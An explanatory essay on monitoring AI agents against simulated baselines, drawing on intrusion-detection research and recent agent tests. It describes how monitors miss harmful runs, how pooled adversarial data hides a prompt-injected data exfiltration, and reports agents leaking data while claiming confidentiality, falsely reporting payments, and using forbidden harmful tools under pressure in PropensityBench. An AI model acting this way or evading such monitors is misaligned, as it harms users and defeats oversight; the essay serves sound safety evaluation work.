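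The arithmetic is less discouraging when one problem affects many runs. Axelsson concedes that his assumptions fit less well when software is looking for a stolen identity, since a thief may behave unusually for days. Similarly, a faulty update to an agent can change thousands of runs at once, so the developer can compare whole groups of runs with the baseline. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alert or ignoring them all. For example, a shop might investigate only after two alerts on the same customer account. If alerts were independent, two honest requests would both trigger alerts 1 time in 40,000 (0.005²), while two attacks would do so 81% of the time. But alerts on one account are unlikely to be independent, since an honest customer with an unusual need will look unusual both times. The shop could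 also miss an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt and doesn't make a second.

### What a threshold guarantees

The developer can set the false alarm rate in advance if new acceptable runs are statistically like the ones used to set the alert threshold. Suppose the developer scores 999 acceptable runs that played no part in building the baseline and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. Under that condition, the next acceptable run's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. This works for any encoding and any deviation score.

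The condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new run in among the old ones would leave the probabilities unchanged. Even then, the 0.5% false alarm rate is an average over the sets of 999 runs the developer might have drawn. For any one set, the long-run rate will usually be between 0.16% and 1%, or 160 to 1,000 false alarms a day.

Real acceptable runs are rarely exchangeable with simulated ones. Customers make spelling mistakes, change their minds and ask about two orders at once, and a simulated customer may do none of this. If 5% of acceptable real runs score above the threshold, there will be 5,000 false alarms a day and precision will drop to about 0.2%. The developer can reduce false alarms by setting the threshold on runs from a limited trial with real users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recommend such trials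 for making test data more like real use, but point out that the trials don't account for changes over time.

The guarantee doesn't cover the share of failures the monitor will catch, because the calculation used no harmful runs. A program that flagged 0.5% of runs at random would meet the guarantee and catch 0.5% of the harmful ones. The refund to the wrong account had the lowest score of all the refund agent's runs, so it would pass under any threshold that let the others through.

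### Why no detector catches every novelty

Even with enough acceptable runs to learn from, a better detector probably could not catch everything else, because for any set of runs it accepts, some possible failure produces only runs from that set. A detector can avoid this only by accepting no runs.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) express this idea as theorems in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising data that come from a different source than the training data. They call the task learnable if a method trained only on normal data can get as close as you like to the best detector available, given enough data. The method must do so for every combination of normal and novel data within a stated range. They prove that the task is not learnable if the range includes every combination.

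One obstacle is overlap, where acceptable and harmful runs can produce the same data. Suppose an encoded trajectory is three times as common among acceptable runs as among harmful ones. To make the fewest errors, a monitor should flag it only if more than 75% of all runs are harmful. A developer who records only acceptable runs cannot learn the three-to-one ratio or the share of harmful runs from them, however many they record.

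*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the task can remain unlearnable even if normal and novel data never overlap, the detector can take any form, and the method can collect as many examples as it needs. This result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The recorded runs are separate points, and novel behaviour can lie in the gaps between them.

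Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a detection method works if there is a known minimum distance between normal and novel data. The method accepts any new run within that distance of a recorded run and flags every other run. Nothing that close can be novel, so the method never misses a novel run. At first it raises many false alarms, but these become rarer as recorded runs fill the normal region. If the normal region also has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many runs are enough. Certain smoothness assumptions, which prevent the probability of either kind of data from changing abruptly, can replace the minimum distance.

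For an agent, the distance depends on the encoding. If the encoding keeps only tool names, a refund to the right account and a refund to the wrong one are at distance zero. A more detailed encoding separates them, but it also creates many more kinds of acceptable run for the developer to record. Fang and colleagues prove that, for one common type of neural network and with no overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. An encoding of ten yes-or-no answers meets this condition, and the developer could eventually see every acceptable combination. But with only ten answers per run, some harmful runs will very likely get the same answers as acceptable ones, and this overlap makes detection unlearnable.

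These theorems concern the worst case within a range of possibilities, so they don't prove that a particular monitor will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between normal and novel cases. But a developer cannot infer from the normal runs alone that future failures will have those properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

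### Four outcomes

The theorems are about novelty, but the developer cares about harm. Taking the two together gives four outcomes that matter for an alarm.

| Outcome | Example from the refund agent | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| New and visible in the encoding | Four refunds to a customer who is owed nothing, where the encoding includes the number of payments | Yes |
| New and invisible in the encoding | A refund to the wrong account, where the encoding includes only tool names | No |
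| Harmful but already in the baseline | A refund without an identity check, which the agent also skipped in simulation | No |
| New and harmless | A direct hand-off to a human colleague because the customer asked for one | Yes |

An alarm looks the same whether the unfamiliar run is harmful or harmless. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) makes this point about agents in hospitals and industrial plants, which may either fail or adapt successfully in an unfamiliar situation. It proposes giving the human operator information about the agent's internal workings along with the alert, to help tell the two apart. The paper reports no experiment, and its framework does not cover attackers.

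Recording more simulated runs reduces the number of harmless surprises, but it doesn't reveal failures that the monitor couldn't already detect. It can also make a fault harder to detect. A fault that affects 1 run in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 runs, and unless someone recognises it and removes the affected runs, the monitor will treat the fault as slightly unusual instead of entirely new. Harmful behaviour made up of ordinary steps can also match a baseline.

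### What pooling hides

Merging the normal, safety and adversarial conditions into one reference adds harmful behaviour directly to the baseline. Suppose the refund agent follows hidden instructions to email a customer's order history to an outside address. It does this in 50 of 1,000 adversarial runs and in none of the 1,000 normal or 1,000 safety runs.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let a run's score be −ln of the frequency of its rarest step, with a minimum frequency of 0.001. Against the normal runs alone, a run with the outside email scores 6.9, the highest possible score. In the pooled reference, the email's frequency is 50/3,000, or 1.7%, so the run scores 4.1. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the pooled scores. If no other step is as rare, the runs with the outside email make up the top 1.7% and all score 4.1, so the threshold is also 4.1. An alert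 requires a score above the threshold, so a successful attack in real use won't cause one.

The effect doesn't depend on these numbers. If adversarial runs make up a share w of the pool, a behaviour with frequency f among them has a frequency of at least w × f in the pool. Its score is then at most

−ln f + ln(1/w).

With three equally weighted conditions, ln(1/w) is about 1.1, so anything the agent often does under attack is only slightly more surprising in the pooled reference than in a reference made only of attacks.

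The developer can repair much of this by removing the runs in which the attack worked, if somebody recognises them. The developer can also weight the conditions by how often they occur in real use. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, the outside email has a weighted frequency of 0.005% and stands out again. But the developer has to guess how common attacks will be, and attackers can change that. Attackers can also change the baseline if the monitor keeps learning from live runs. Axelsson mentions the danger that an attacker will gradually train a detector to classify illegitimate activity as ordinary.

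### Testing rare situations on purpose

A developer doesn't have to wait for rare situations to come up by chance. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the possible situations into groups, called strata, and tests each one separately. If stratum k accounts for a share wₖ of real use and the agent fails in a proportion pₖ of its runs there, the overall failure rate is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

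In the payment example, a random sample of 3,000 cases contains about three timeouts, and three clean runs wouldn't exclude even a 60% failure rate. If the developer instead simulates 1,000 timeouts, the agent will pay twice in about 50 of them. Multiplying that 5% by the share of timeouts in real use (0.1%) gives the correct figure of five double payments a day, and the developer can also work out what would happen in an outage. If all 1,000 runs were clean, the rule of three would put the failure rate for timeouts below 0.3%, because the rule applies within a stratum, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for groups of patients in drug trials.

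Stratified sampling assumes that the developer knows each stratum's share of real use, that the simulated timeouts resemble real ones, and that the list of strata is complete. If nobody thinks to include a stratum for timeouts, timeouts get no weight in the estimate.

Importance sampling deals with a different kind of rarity, where the situation is common but the model seldom responds badly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply to each. After 10,000 replies per request, it had complied at least once with 74%.

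To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, then correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability that the real model gives reply x and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does, each harmful reply from the unsafe version counts as p(x)/q(x) of a harmful reply. Suppose the real model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in five. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, each counting on average as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply. These fractions add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In tests on harmful requests, made-up facts and flattery of the user, the method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

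The unsafe version must be able to produce every reply the real model can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by, for example, mixing the two models' probabilities. But if the unsafe version fails in a particular way only very rarely, 500 samples will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs a judge that recognises harm. An accurate rate for one request may not apply to another, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording could alter the rate by several orders of magnitude. They tested replies to requests, not agents. In a long run with many tool calls, the ratio is a product of many terms and becomes much less stable.

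Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a related idea to forecast failures. Two queries that both produced safe replies may still carry very different risks, so the researchers measure each query's probability p of producing the bad behaviour. They convert the ten highest probabilities to scores, −ln(−ln p), and plot these against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, using at most 1,000 test queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

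This method improves on the rule of three, which gives only an upper bound when the count is zero. But Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they have to name the behaviour before they can measure its probability. The forecast also uses only ten points, so it can change with the particular queries in the test.

### Prohibitions and representative scenarios

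An explicit prohibition avoids the problem of rarity. Software can check every refund against the rule "never refund more than the customer paid", and the check works equally well whether the agent breaks the rule once in 10 runs or once in 10 million. An exact rule also causes few false alarms.

Beznosov distinguishes rules that list forbidden patterns from rules that specify correct operation. A list of forbidden patterns usually has a very low false alarm rate but catches only known attacks. A specification of correct operation treats everything outside it as an error, so it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. His example is rdist, a program for distributing files, whose only permitted file operations are opening certain files, creating files in one temporary folder and changing the permissions of the files it created.

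rdist can be specified this completely because it does so little, but an agent's instructions include goals such as "escalate appropriately", which *Beyond Component Testing* gives as an example of a partial, context-dependent requirement. A prohibition also works only if the monitor can observe the relevant facts. If the order database shows the wrong price, the agent can refund too much without breaking the rule. According to Axelsson, researchers were already suggesting in 1988 that intrusion detectors combine descriptions of known attacks with a search for unusual behaviour, to detect a wide range of violations.

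The remaining reply is to choose simulated scenarios that represent real use. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, regard this as the main weakness of current agent testing. They propose dividing the possible scenarios into regions by task, type of tool, length of interaction and severity of consequences, among other things, then giving each scenario s a weight w(s). If m(s) is the agent's result in scenario s, its overall result is

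Σ w(s) m(s) / Σ w(s).

What the result means depends on how the scenarios are weighted. Weighting them by how often they occur in real use gives an estimate of average behaviour after release. Giving dangerous scenarios more weight measures how well the agent handles danger, which Qi and colleagues are careful not to call an estimate of real performance. In the timeout example, if the agent never fails in ordinary cases, weighting ordinary cases and timeouts equally would produce a failure rate of 2.5%, 500 times the rate in normal use. That figure could still be useful for comparing two agents.

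The developer of a new product can't weight scenarios in proportion to real use, because they don't yet know what real use looks like. The set of scenarios must also be large to represent rare events. Qi and colleagues changed one agent's safeguards and reduced its violations on 24 scenarios from four (16.7%) to one (4.2%). They then applied the same changes to 13 systems and tested them on 100 scenarios. All 13 improved, and two achieved perfect results. By the rule of three, a perfect record on 100 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use.

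## What intrusion detection learned from simulated baselines

Security researchers struggled with unrepresentative scenarios long before anyone built AI agents from language models. In the 1990s they wanted software that could recognise new kinds of break-in, so they recorded how computers normally behave, often in an artificial environment, and looked for deviations. Some later compared these artificial records with records from real computers and networks.

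### Profiles of people and programs

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, on which many later systems are based. Software following her model keeps a statistical profile of each user's past activity, compares each new action with it, reports anything abnormal and updates the profile as habits change. If an office worker usually opens about 40 files a day, a day with 900 will stand out, but the cause could be a thief with her password or a move to a new computer. The model is not specific to any type of attack, so it can in principle detect new types.

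People are hard to profile because they do many different things and their habits change. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) instead profiled Unix programs that run with administrator rights. Each of these programs does a narrow job in much the same way every day, and an attacker who takes control of one can often take over the whole computer.

### A database of short sequences

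Whenever a program opens a file, sends data or starts another program, it makes a request to the operating system, known as a system call. Forrest and colleagues recorded the names of these calls in order and ignored their arguments. For each call, they noted which calls came one place later, two places later and so on, up to a fixed limit. Their worked example has a limit of three places and this normal run:

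open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Here mmap makes a file available in memory, and getrlimit returns the limit on how much of a resource the program may use. The run produces the following database.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
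| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose a later run has open instead of mmap in fourth place:

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Four pairs in this run are missing from the database: open three places after open, open two places after read, open directly after open, and getrlimit two places after open. A run of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs at most k places apart, which here is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The mismatch rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%.

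Looking only one place ahead would have found one mismatch instead of four. Looking further ahead keeps some of the context that the refund agent's Markov chain discards. But the database records only whether a pair has occurred, not how often, so the five simulated runs in which the refund agent skipped the policy check would be enough to make skipping it count as normal.

Most of the experiments were on sendmail, a program that sends and receives email. Forrest and colleagues built its baseline much as a developer would build one for an agent. They listed the ways ordinary email varies, then wrote 112 artificial messages to cover them, including forwarded mail, bounced mail, encrypted files and messages of up to 300,000 bytes. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries for sequences of length six. Almost all the new patterns appeared within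 the first 3,000 calls.

Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail, with mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% for sequences of length six. Attacks and faults produced smaller differences. The table gives the mismatch rates for three sequence lengths. The printing attack was on lpr, a different program with its own baseline.

| Behaviour | Length 5 | Length 6 | Length 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
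| Attack that adds an email to a protected file | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| Attack with an oversized log message (four runs) | 1.4–4.1% | 1.5–4.2% | 1.7–5.3% |
| Attack through an old "decode" mail address | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Attack through the printing program | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.4–1.4% | 0.4–1.7% | 0.6–2.7% |
| Mail forwarded in a circle, with no attacker | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

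These results were encouraging because the baseline contained no information about any of the attacks. But the mismatch rate didn't reliably indicate harm. Accidentally forwarding mail in a circle produced a higher rate than two successful attacks. The researchers also set no alert threshold and didn't test the method on a mail server in regular use, so the experiment doesn't establish a false alarm rate.

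The method works when an attack makes a program do something unusual, such as run the attacker's code or enter a rare error state. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an attacker who seizes a file after a program creates it but before the program restricts access to it, because the program still makes its normal calls. Slides by McHugh for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University describe a version of an attack that gives the attacker full administrator rights but contains no "minimal foreign sequence" (a shortest stretch of calls that is absent from the baseline). *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, by Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, compares several ways of modelling recorded sequences, but a better model of the order of calls can't recover information that the recording left out.

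### Artificial and live baselines

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, compared two ways of collecting normal behaviour: running a program in an isolated environment in as many normal ways as possible, and recording it while people used it for their work. They stored whole sequences of ten system calls and scored each new sequence by the number of positions in which it differed from the closest recorded one.

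The false alarm rate on artificial data was zero by construction, because the database contained every normal variation the researchers had produced. They could have held out some of the artificial runs and counted alarms on those, but they considered the choice of runs arbitrary, which would have made the rate arbitrary too. Holding out simulated scenarios for an agent has the same limitation. It tests whether the baseline extends to other situations the developer thought of, and the result depends on which ones the developer holds out.

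The live recordings were of lpr, the printing program. At the University of New Mexico, Hofmeyr and colleagues traced 1,234 print jobs on one computer over 13 weeks. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they traced 2,766 jobs on 77 computers over two weeks. The artificial baseline for lpr had 198 distinct sequences, while the New Mexico recordings had 569 and the MIT recordings had 876. The artificial baseline therefore missed at least 678 of the MIT sequences, or 77%. The artificial jobs had included text files, several printers and even an attempt to print a file that didn't exist.

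The two live baselines also differed. In one comparison, only 40% of the New Mexico sequences and 29% of the MIT sequences appeared in both. Both baselines still detected the printing attack, and 16 of the 17 sequences flagged as unfamiliar at MIT were also flagged in New Mexico. A baseline can therefore describe normal use at another site poorly and still catch a particular attack.

To estimate the false alarm rate, Hofmeyr and colleagues repeatedly built a baseline from about 700 randomly chosen MIT jobs and tested it on the rest. This produced about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the size of the baseline halved the rate. Some of the false alarms were still useful because they revealed computers that were missing a printer file or had run out of disk space. These rates are favourable to the method because the researchers set the threshold at the level needed to detect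 the one printing attack they had. A developer worried about novel failures has no such example to set the threshold with.

When a baseline is recorded on a live system, an attack may already be under way. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the printing attack because it needed 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the system never had more than 200 in a day. No such check exists for an unknown attack. Recording in an isolated environment keeps attackers out, but the baseline will probably be incomplete.

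### The DARPA evaluations

Networks were harder to study than single programs because nobody can know the intention behind every connection on a real network. According to KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, this is why MIT Lincoln Laboratory used artificial data to test intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the American defence research agency. The laboratory built a closed network to imitate an Air Force base, generated ordinary traffic with software and added attacks by hand, so it knew which connections were attacks.

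The 1998 DARPA evaluation tested ten systems with 38 kinds of attack on four target computers and measured false alarms over weeks of background traffic. *Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000) describes a second round with three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data. Outside researchers could also use the recordings, so the simulated traffic became a common reference for normal traffic.

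In 2000 John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon published *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique of both rounds. It calls the evaluation a monumental undertaking but argues that some of its methods were questionable and may have biased the results. In particular, the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated the test data. Without such validation, a false alarm rate measured on the artificial network did not reliably indicate the rate on a real one.

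Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server. They found signs of artefacts, which are patterns created by the simulation itself. One was in a counter that every data packet carries and that each router on its path reduces by one. Values of 126 and 253 occurred only in attack traffic, while most ordinary packets had 127 or 254. A detector could catch an attack it had never seen by its unusual counter value, without detecting anything about the attack itself. It would also raise very few false alarms, because the simulated background traffic was so regular.

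Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation and tested five detection algorithms on both versions. The algorithms caught fewer attacks in the mixed traffic, but the reasons for the detections were more plausible. Mahoney applies the same criticism to his own work in *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies*. His best system, trained only on traffic without attacks, detected 75% of novel attacks by unauthorised users with ten false alarms a day. He calls the result misleading because the background traffic is simulated and his algorithms are sensitive to artefacts.

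There was still a strong case for the evaluations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation* calls the recordings the first standard collection for testing network intrusion detectors, and the tests the first that were formal and repeatable. The alternatives were much smaller. A 1994 study used four attacks on one computer, and a 1999 comparison of ten commercial products used 12 attacks and didn't measure false alarms. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, maintains that both the traffic and the attacks were realistic, and presents a new test bed that lets other people run their own evaluations. KDnuggets notes that researchers were still using the old data in 2007 because they had nothing better.

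A shared artificial test is useful for comparing detectors, even if it can't predict how many false alarms they will raise in real use. But the comparison is fair only if artefacts of the simulation help all the detectors equally. Mahoney and Chan show how this condition can fail, since a detector that happens to use the packet counter will beat a better one that ignores it. Publishing the data at least let critics find the problem.

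### Why anomaly detection remained rare in practice

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, but hardly any were in operational use. Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue in *Outside the Closed World* that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks machine learning does well. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then sorts new messages into the same two groups. An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic alone and has to recognise attacks unlike anything in its training data.

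Errors are also more serious in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a security analyst has to investigate every false alarm, and one missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, most alerts can be false, as in Axelsson's example. An alert may also show only that a connection is unusual, leaving the analyst to work out whether it matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap.

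The remaining difficulties they list are the diversity of network traffic, the shortage of suitable data for evaluation, and opponents who can adapt to a detector. Because traffic is diverse, even a single network may have no stable normal pattern to learn. The shortage of data makes it hard to find this out before installing the detector.

Stanford lecture slides that cite Sommer and Paxson recommend giving a detector a narrow scope, combining measurements over suitable intervals and supplying information that helps an analyst inspect alerts quickly. They also suggest using machine learning to find the features that matter, then building a simpler detector around them. For the refund agent, the simulated runs might show that nearly all legitimate cases involve a single payment. The developer could then require approval for a second payment, without running an anomaly detector.

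### From Unix programs to AI agents

The warning about artefacts applies to agents. Suppose one language model writes all the simulated attacks on the refund agent and always formats the date on a fake receipt the same way. A detector could learn the date format and perform very well until a real attacker uses another format. As in Mahoney and Chan's experiment, the developer can mix in records of real use, perhaps from a limited trial, and check why the detector flagged each run. An alert is justified if a receipt contains instructions to the agent, but not if it only has an unusual date format.

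An isolated environment protects an agent's baseline less than it protected sendmail's. The main danger to sendmail was an outside attacker, so Hofmeyr and colleagues could treat behaviour recorded without one as acceptable. But an agent can misbehave without an attacker, so the developer also has to inspect the simulated runs before using them as a reference.

Agents also vary much more from run to run. Forrest and colleagues' method relied on a program's code being fixed and making its system calls at fixed places, which is why so few new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. An agent's choices aren't fixed in this way, so it is more like Denning's users than like sendmail. Hofmeyr and colleagues suspected that user behaviour might require probabilities instead of a simple list of permitted sequences. How much more an agent varies depends partly on its job and on how its behaviour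 is encoded. A refund agent with a handful of tools may soon have produced all its usual sequences of tool calls, but a coding agent can write a new program in every run. Recording system calls, as some researchers now do for agents, doesn't remove this variation, because each new program will make its own sequence of calls.

The semantic gap is narrower for agents because much of a trajectory is readable. A reviewer who sees four refunds can read the customer's request and the agent's reply, whereas a list of system calls doesn't show what a user wanted. But the text can be false or incomplete. A customer can invent a reason for four refunds, and the agent's explanation may leave out what led it to pay them.

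A baseline is harder to build when tasks change daily. The printing program did the same job all year, so doubling the number of recorded jobs halved the false alarms. An office agent may work on a tax return on Monday and a product launch on Tuesday, and a month of recordings may not cover the next month's tasks. The advice to narrow the scope is useful here. The agent's conversations will change with every assignment, but the list of accounts it may pay should change much less, so an alarm on payments to new accounts is more likely to stay reliable than one on the whole trajectory.

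## Experiments on agents in normal, safety and adversarial conditions

An office agent may treat hazards the same way even if its tasks change every day. If agents that do ordinary work well also handled hazards and attackers well, a developer could simulate only ordinary work, the easiest condition to build, and infer how an agent would behave in the other conditions. Several recent experiments can test this because the researchers chose which hazards, pressures or attackers each agent would meet.

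### Sensitive data without an attacker

In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea reported a joint test of how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three models 12 tasks from offices, customer service and personal life. Two of the unnamed models, A and B, are closed, and the third, C, is open-weight, so anyone can download it. Each institute built its own environment and ran every model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. Most of the tools were working copies filled with invented data, although the Korean environment also used live services.

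All 12 tasks contained a hazard, so all are safety conditions. In one, the agent welcomed new employees using files that also held passwords. In another, it wrote public help articles from private support records. The institutes didn't repeat the tasks without the sensitive data, so the closest thing to a normal-condition result is the score for completing the task. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password for software). A run was fully correct if it met all the correctness criteria, and fully safe if it met all the safety criteria that applied.

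| Tasks and model | Singapore: correct | Singapore: safe | Singapore: both | Korea: correct | Korea: safe | Korea: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six tasks, A | 38% | 52% | 17% | 42% | 57% | 15% |
| Singapore's six tasks, B | 58% | 100% | 58% | 35% | 98% | 35% |
| Singapore's six tasks, C | 50% | 55% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 27% |
| Korea's six tasks, A | 71% | 46% | 21% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
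| Korea's six tasks, B | 75% | 60% | 36% | 67% | 53% | 32% |
| Korea's six tasks, C | 65% | 37% | 19% | 50% | 38% | 18% |

No model was fully correct and fully safe throughout. Model B came closest on safety. All 60 of its runs on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's environment were safe, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 5%. In the Korean environment, it failed a safety criterion in one of 60 runs on the same tasks.

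Runs that completed the task correctly were no safer than runs that got part of it wrong. On Korea's tasks in Singapore's environment, the three models together were fully safe in 42 of their 115 fully correct runs (37%), but in 36 of the 48 runs in which they got part of the task wrong (75%). Some of this difference is probably because an agent that never publishes its report can't leak anything in it, and the tasks also vary in difficulty. On Singapore's own tasks, the shares were nearly equal (67% and 71%). A developer who kept only the successful runs as examples of normal behaviour could therefore end up with a reference that contains many leaks.

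The starkest case is a delivery inquiry in which a pushy customer asks who supplied a late laptop and at what price. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in all 20 of their runs but broke at least one safety rule every time, while Model B broke none. The scenario is close to adversarial because the customer presses for information the agent is not allowed to give, but it contains no hidden instructions or deception.

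A baseline also depends on the simulator. With the same models, tasks and scoring criteria, Model B's share of fully correct runs on Singapore's tasks was 58% in one environment and 35% in the other. The share of fully safe runs never differed by more than eight percentage points between the environments. Rates of careless data handling may therefore be more consistent across simulators than rates of task success, but this conclusion is tentative because averages over six tasks can hide opposite changes in individual tasks.

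Baek and colleagues recorded complete trajectories, including the agents' reasoning, then reduced them to scores that leave out much of this detail. In one run, a refund agent reasoned that it must not reveal an internal risk flag on a customer's account, revealed it in a message to the customer, and then noted that it had kept the flag confidential. A baseline that records only tool names would miss this leak. In the onboarding task, agents emailed new employees at guessed addresses at least eight times instead of looking up the real ones. The same baseline could catch this failure because the lookup that normally comes before the email is missing.

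### Errors by simulated users and automated judges

A fourth model played the users and scored the runs, and it made mistakes in both roles. In a flight-booking task, an agent reported that it had paid but couldn't find the reservation, and asked the user for the details. The simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price, and the agent continued the task using them. In another run, the simulated user offered to book the flight itself, which ended the test early. Baek and colleagues got the simulated user to make up details less often by giving it more facts about the scenario and telling it to keep to them.

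In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to behave like an assistant. One, playing an executive who wanted a meeting arranged, offered to arrange it and asked the agent where the notes were. The conversations usually recovered within a few turns, and the scores didn't seem to drop. But a behaviour baseline is more sensitive than a score, because it would include the extra turns and the agent's confused replies as normal behaviour, although real customers rarely act this way.

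People reviewed a tenth of the runs to check the judge. They agreed with it on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. Each run has about 11 criteria, so small error rates add up. Agreement on whole runs was therefore lower, at 91.7% in Singapore's sample. The 18 disagreements in Korea's sample could affect as many as half of its roughly 36 runs, or only a few if many fall in the same runs.

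Most disagreements were about interpretation rather than facts. For example, the judge correctly identified that an agent had promised an attachment and sent none. But when another agent summarised a list of software issues after reading only their titles, the judge credited it with protecting the sensitive data inside them. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable, because the agent had never seen the data it was supposed to remove. This kind of error is more serious for a baseline, which would then record a hazard as handled when the agent never encountered it. It can also affect many runs, since 19% of Model C's safety criteria on Korea's tasks in the Korean environment were not applicable.

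Agents' own accounts were less reliable than the judge. One agent in the flight-booking task said it could see a message confirming payment, though no such message appeared in anything the website returned, and then added two flights to a real calendar. (A few agents in this task also remarked that the website looked like a test.)

### Pressure to use a forbidden tool

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tempts agents to break an explicit rule, whereas the hazards in the joint test were in the data. Its 979 scenarios cover computer security, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, in which an agent copies itself or gathers resources without permission. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful. The instructions say that both tools will complete the task, forbid the harmful one and describe the damage it would do.

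The instructions are misleading, because the safe tool always returns an error. The agent also learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, so there is nothing it can repair. It can keep trying, give up or use the harmful tool. It then receives up to 12 messages from increasingly senior people, each adding more pressure. The pressure takes one of six forms, such as a deadline, financial losses, the threat of replacement or a hint that nobody is checking. Combining the scenarios with the six forms gives 5,874 tasks. The agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each one, and the run ends as soon as it calls the harmful tool.

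Sehwag and colleagues measured the share of tasks in which each of 12 models used the harmful tool, averaged over three evaluations. They then gave the tool an innocent name and repeated the test.

| Model | No pressure | Maximum pressure | Maximum pressure, innocent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
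| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically without pressure, but under maximum pressure one used the harmful tool in about an eighth of tasks and the other in more than three quarters. A developer who tested them only without pressure would have had no reason to prefer either model.

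The result without pressure still has some value. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.64, where 1 means the models are in the same order in both and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the score for maximum pressure counts a harmful call at any point in the run, including before the first message. Counting calls this way also means that the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is not purely an effect of pressure, since a model that holds out through every message has up to 156 turns in which to use the harmful tool, compared with 12 without pressure. But pressure clearly matters, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message.

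o4-mini used the tool almost four times as often after it was renamed, although its function and warning stayed the same. This is a practical reason to rebuild a baseline after even a cosmetic change to an agent's tools. Questioning an agent also cannot replace running it. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time.

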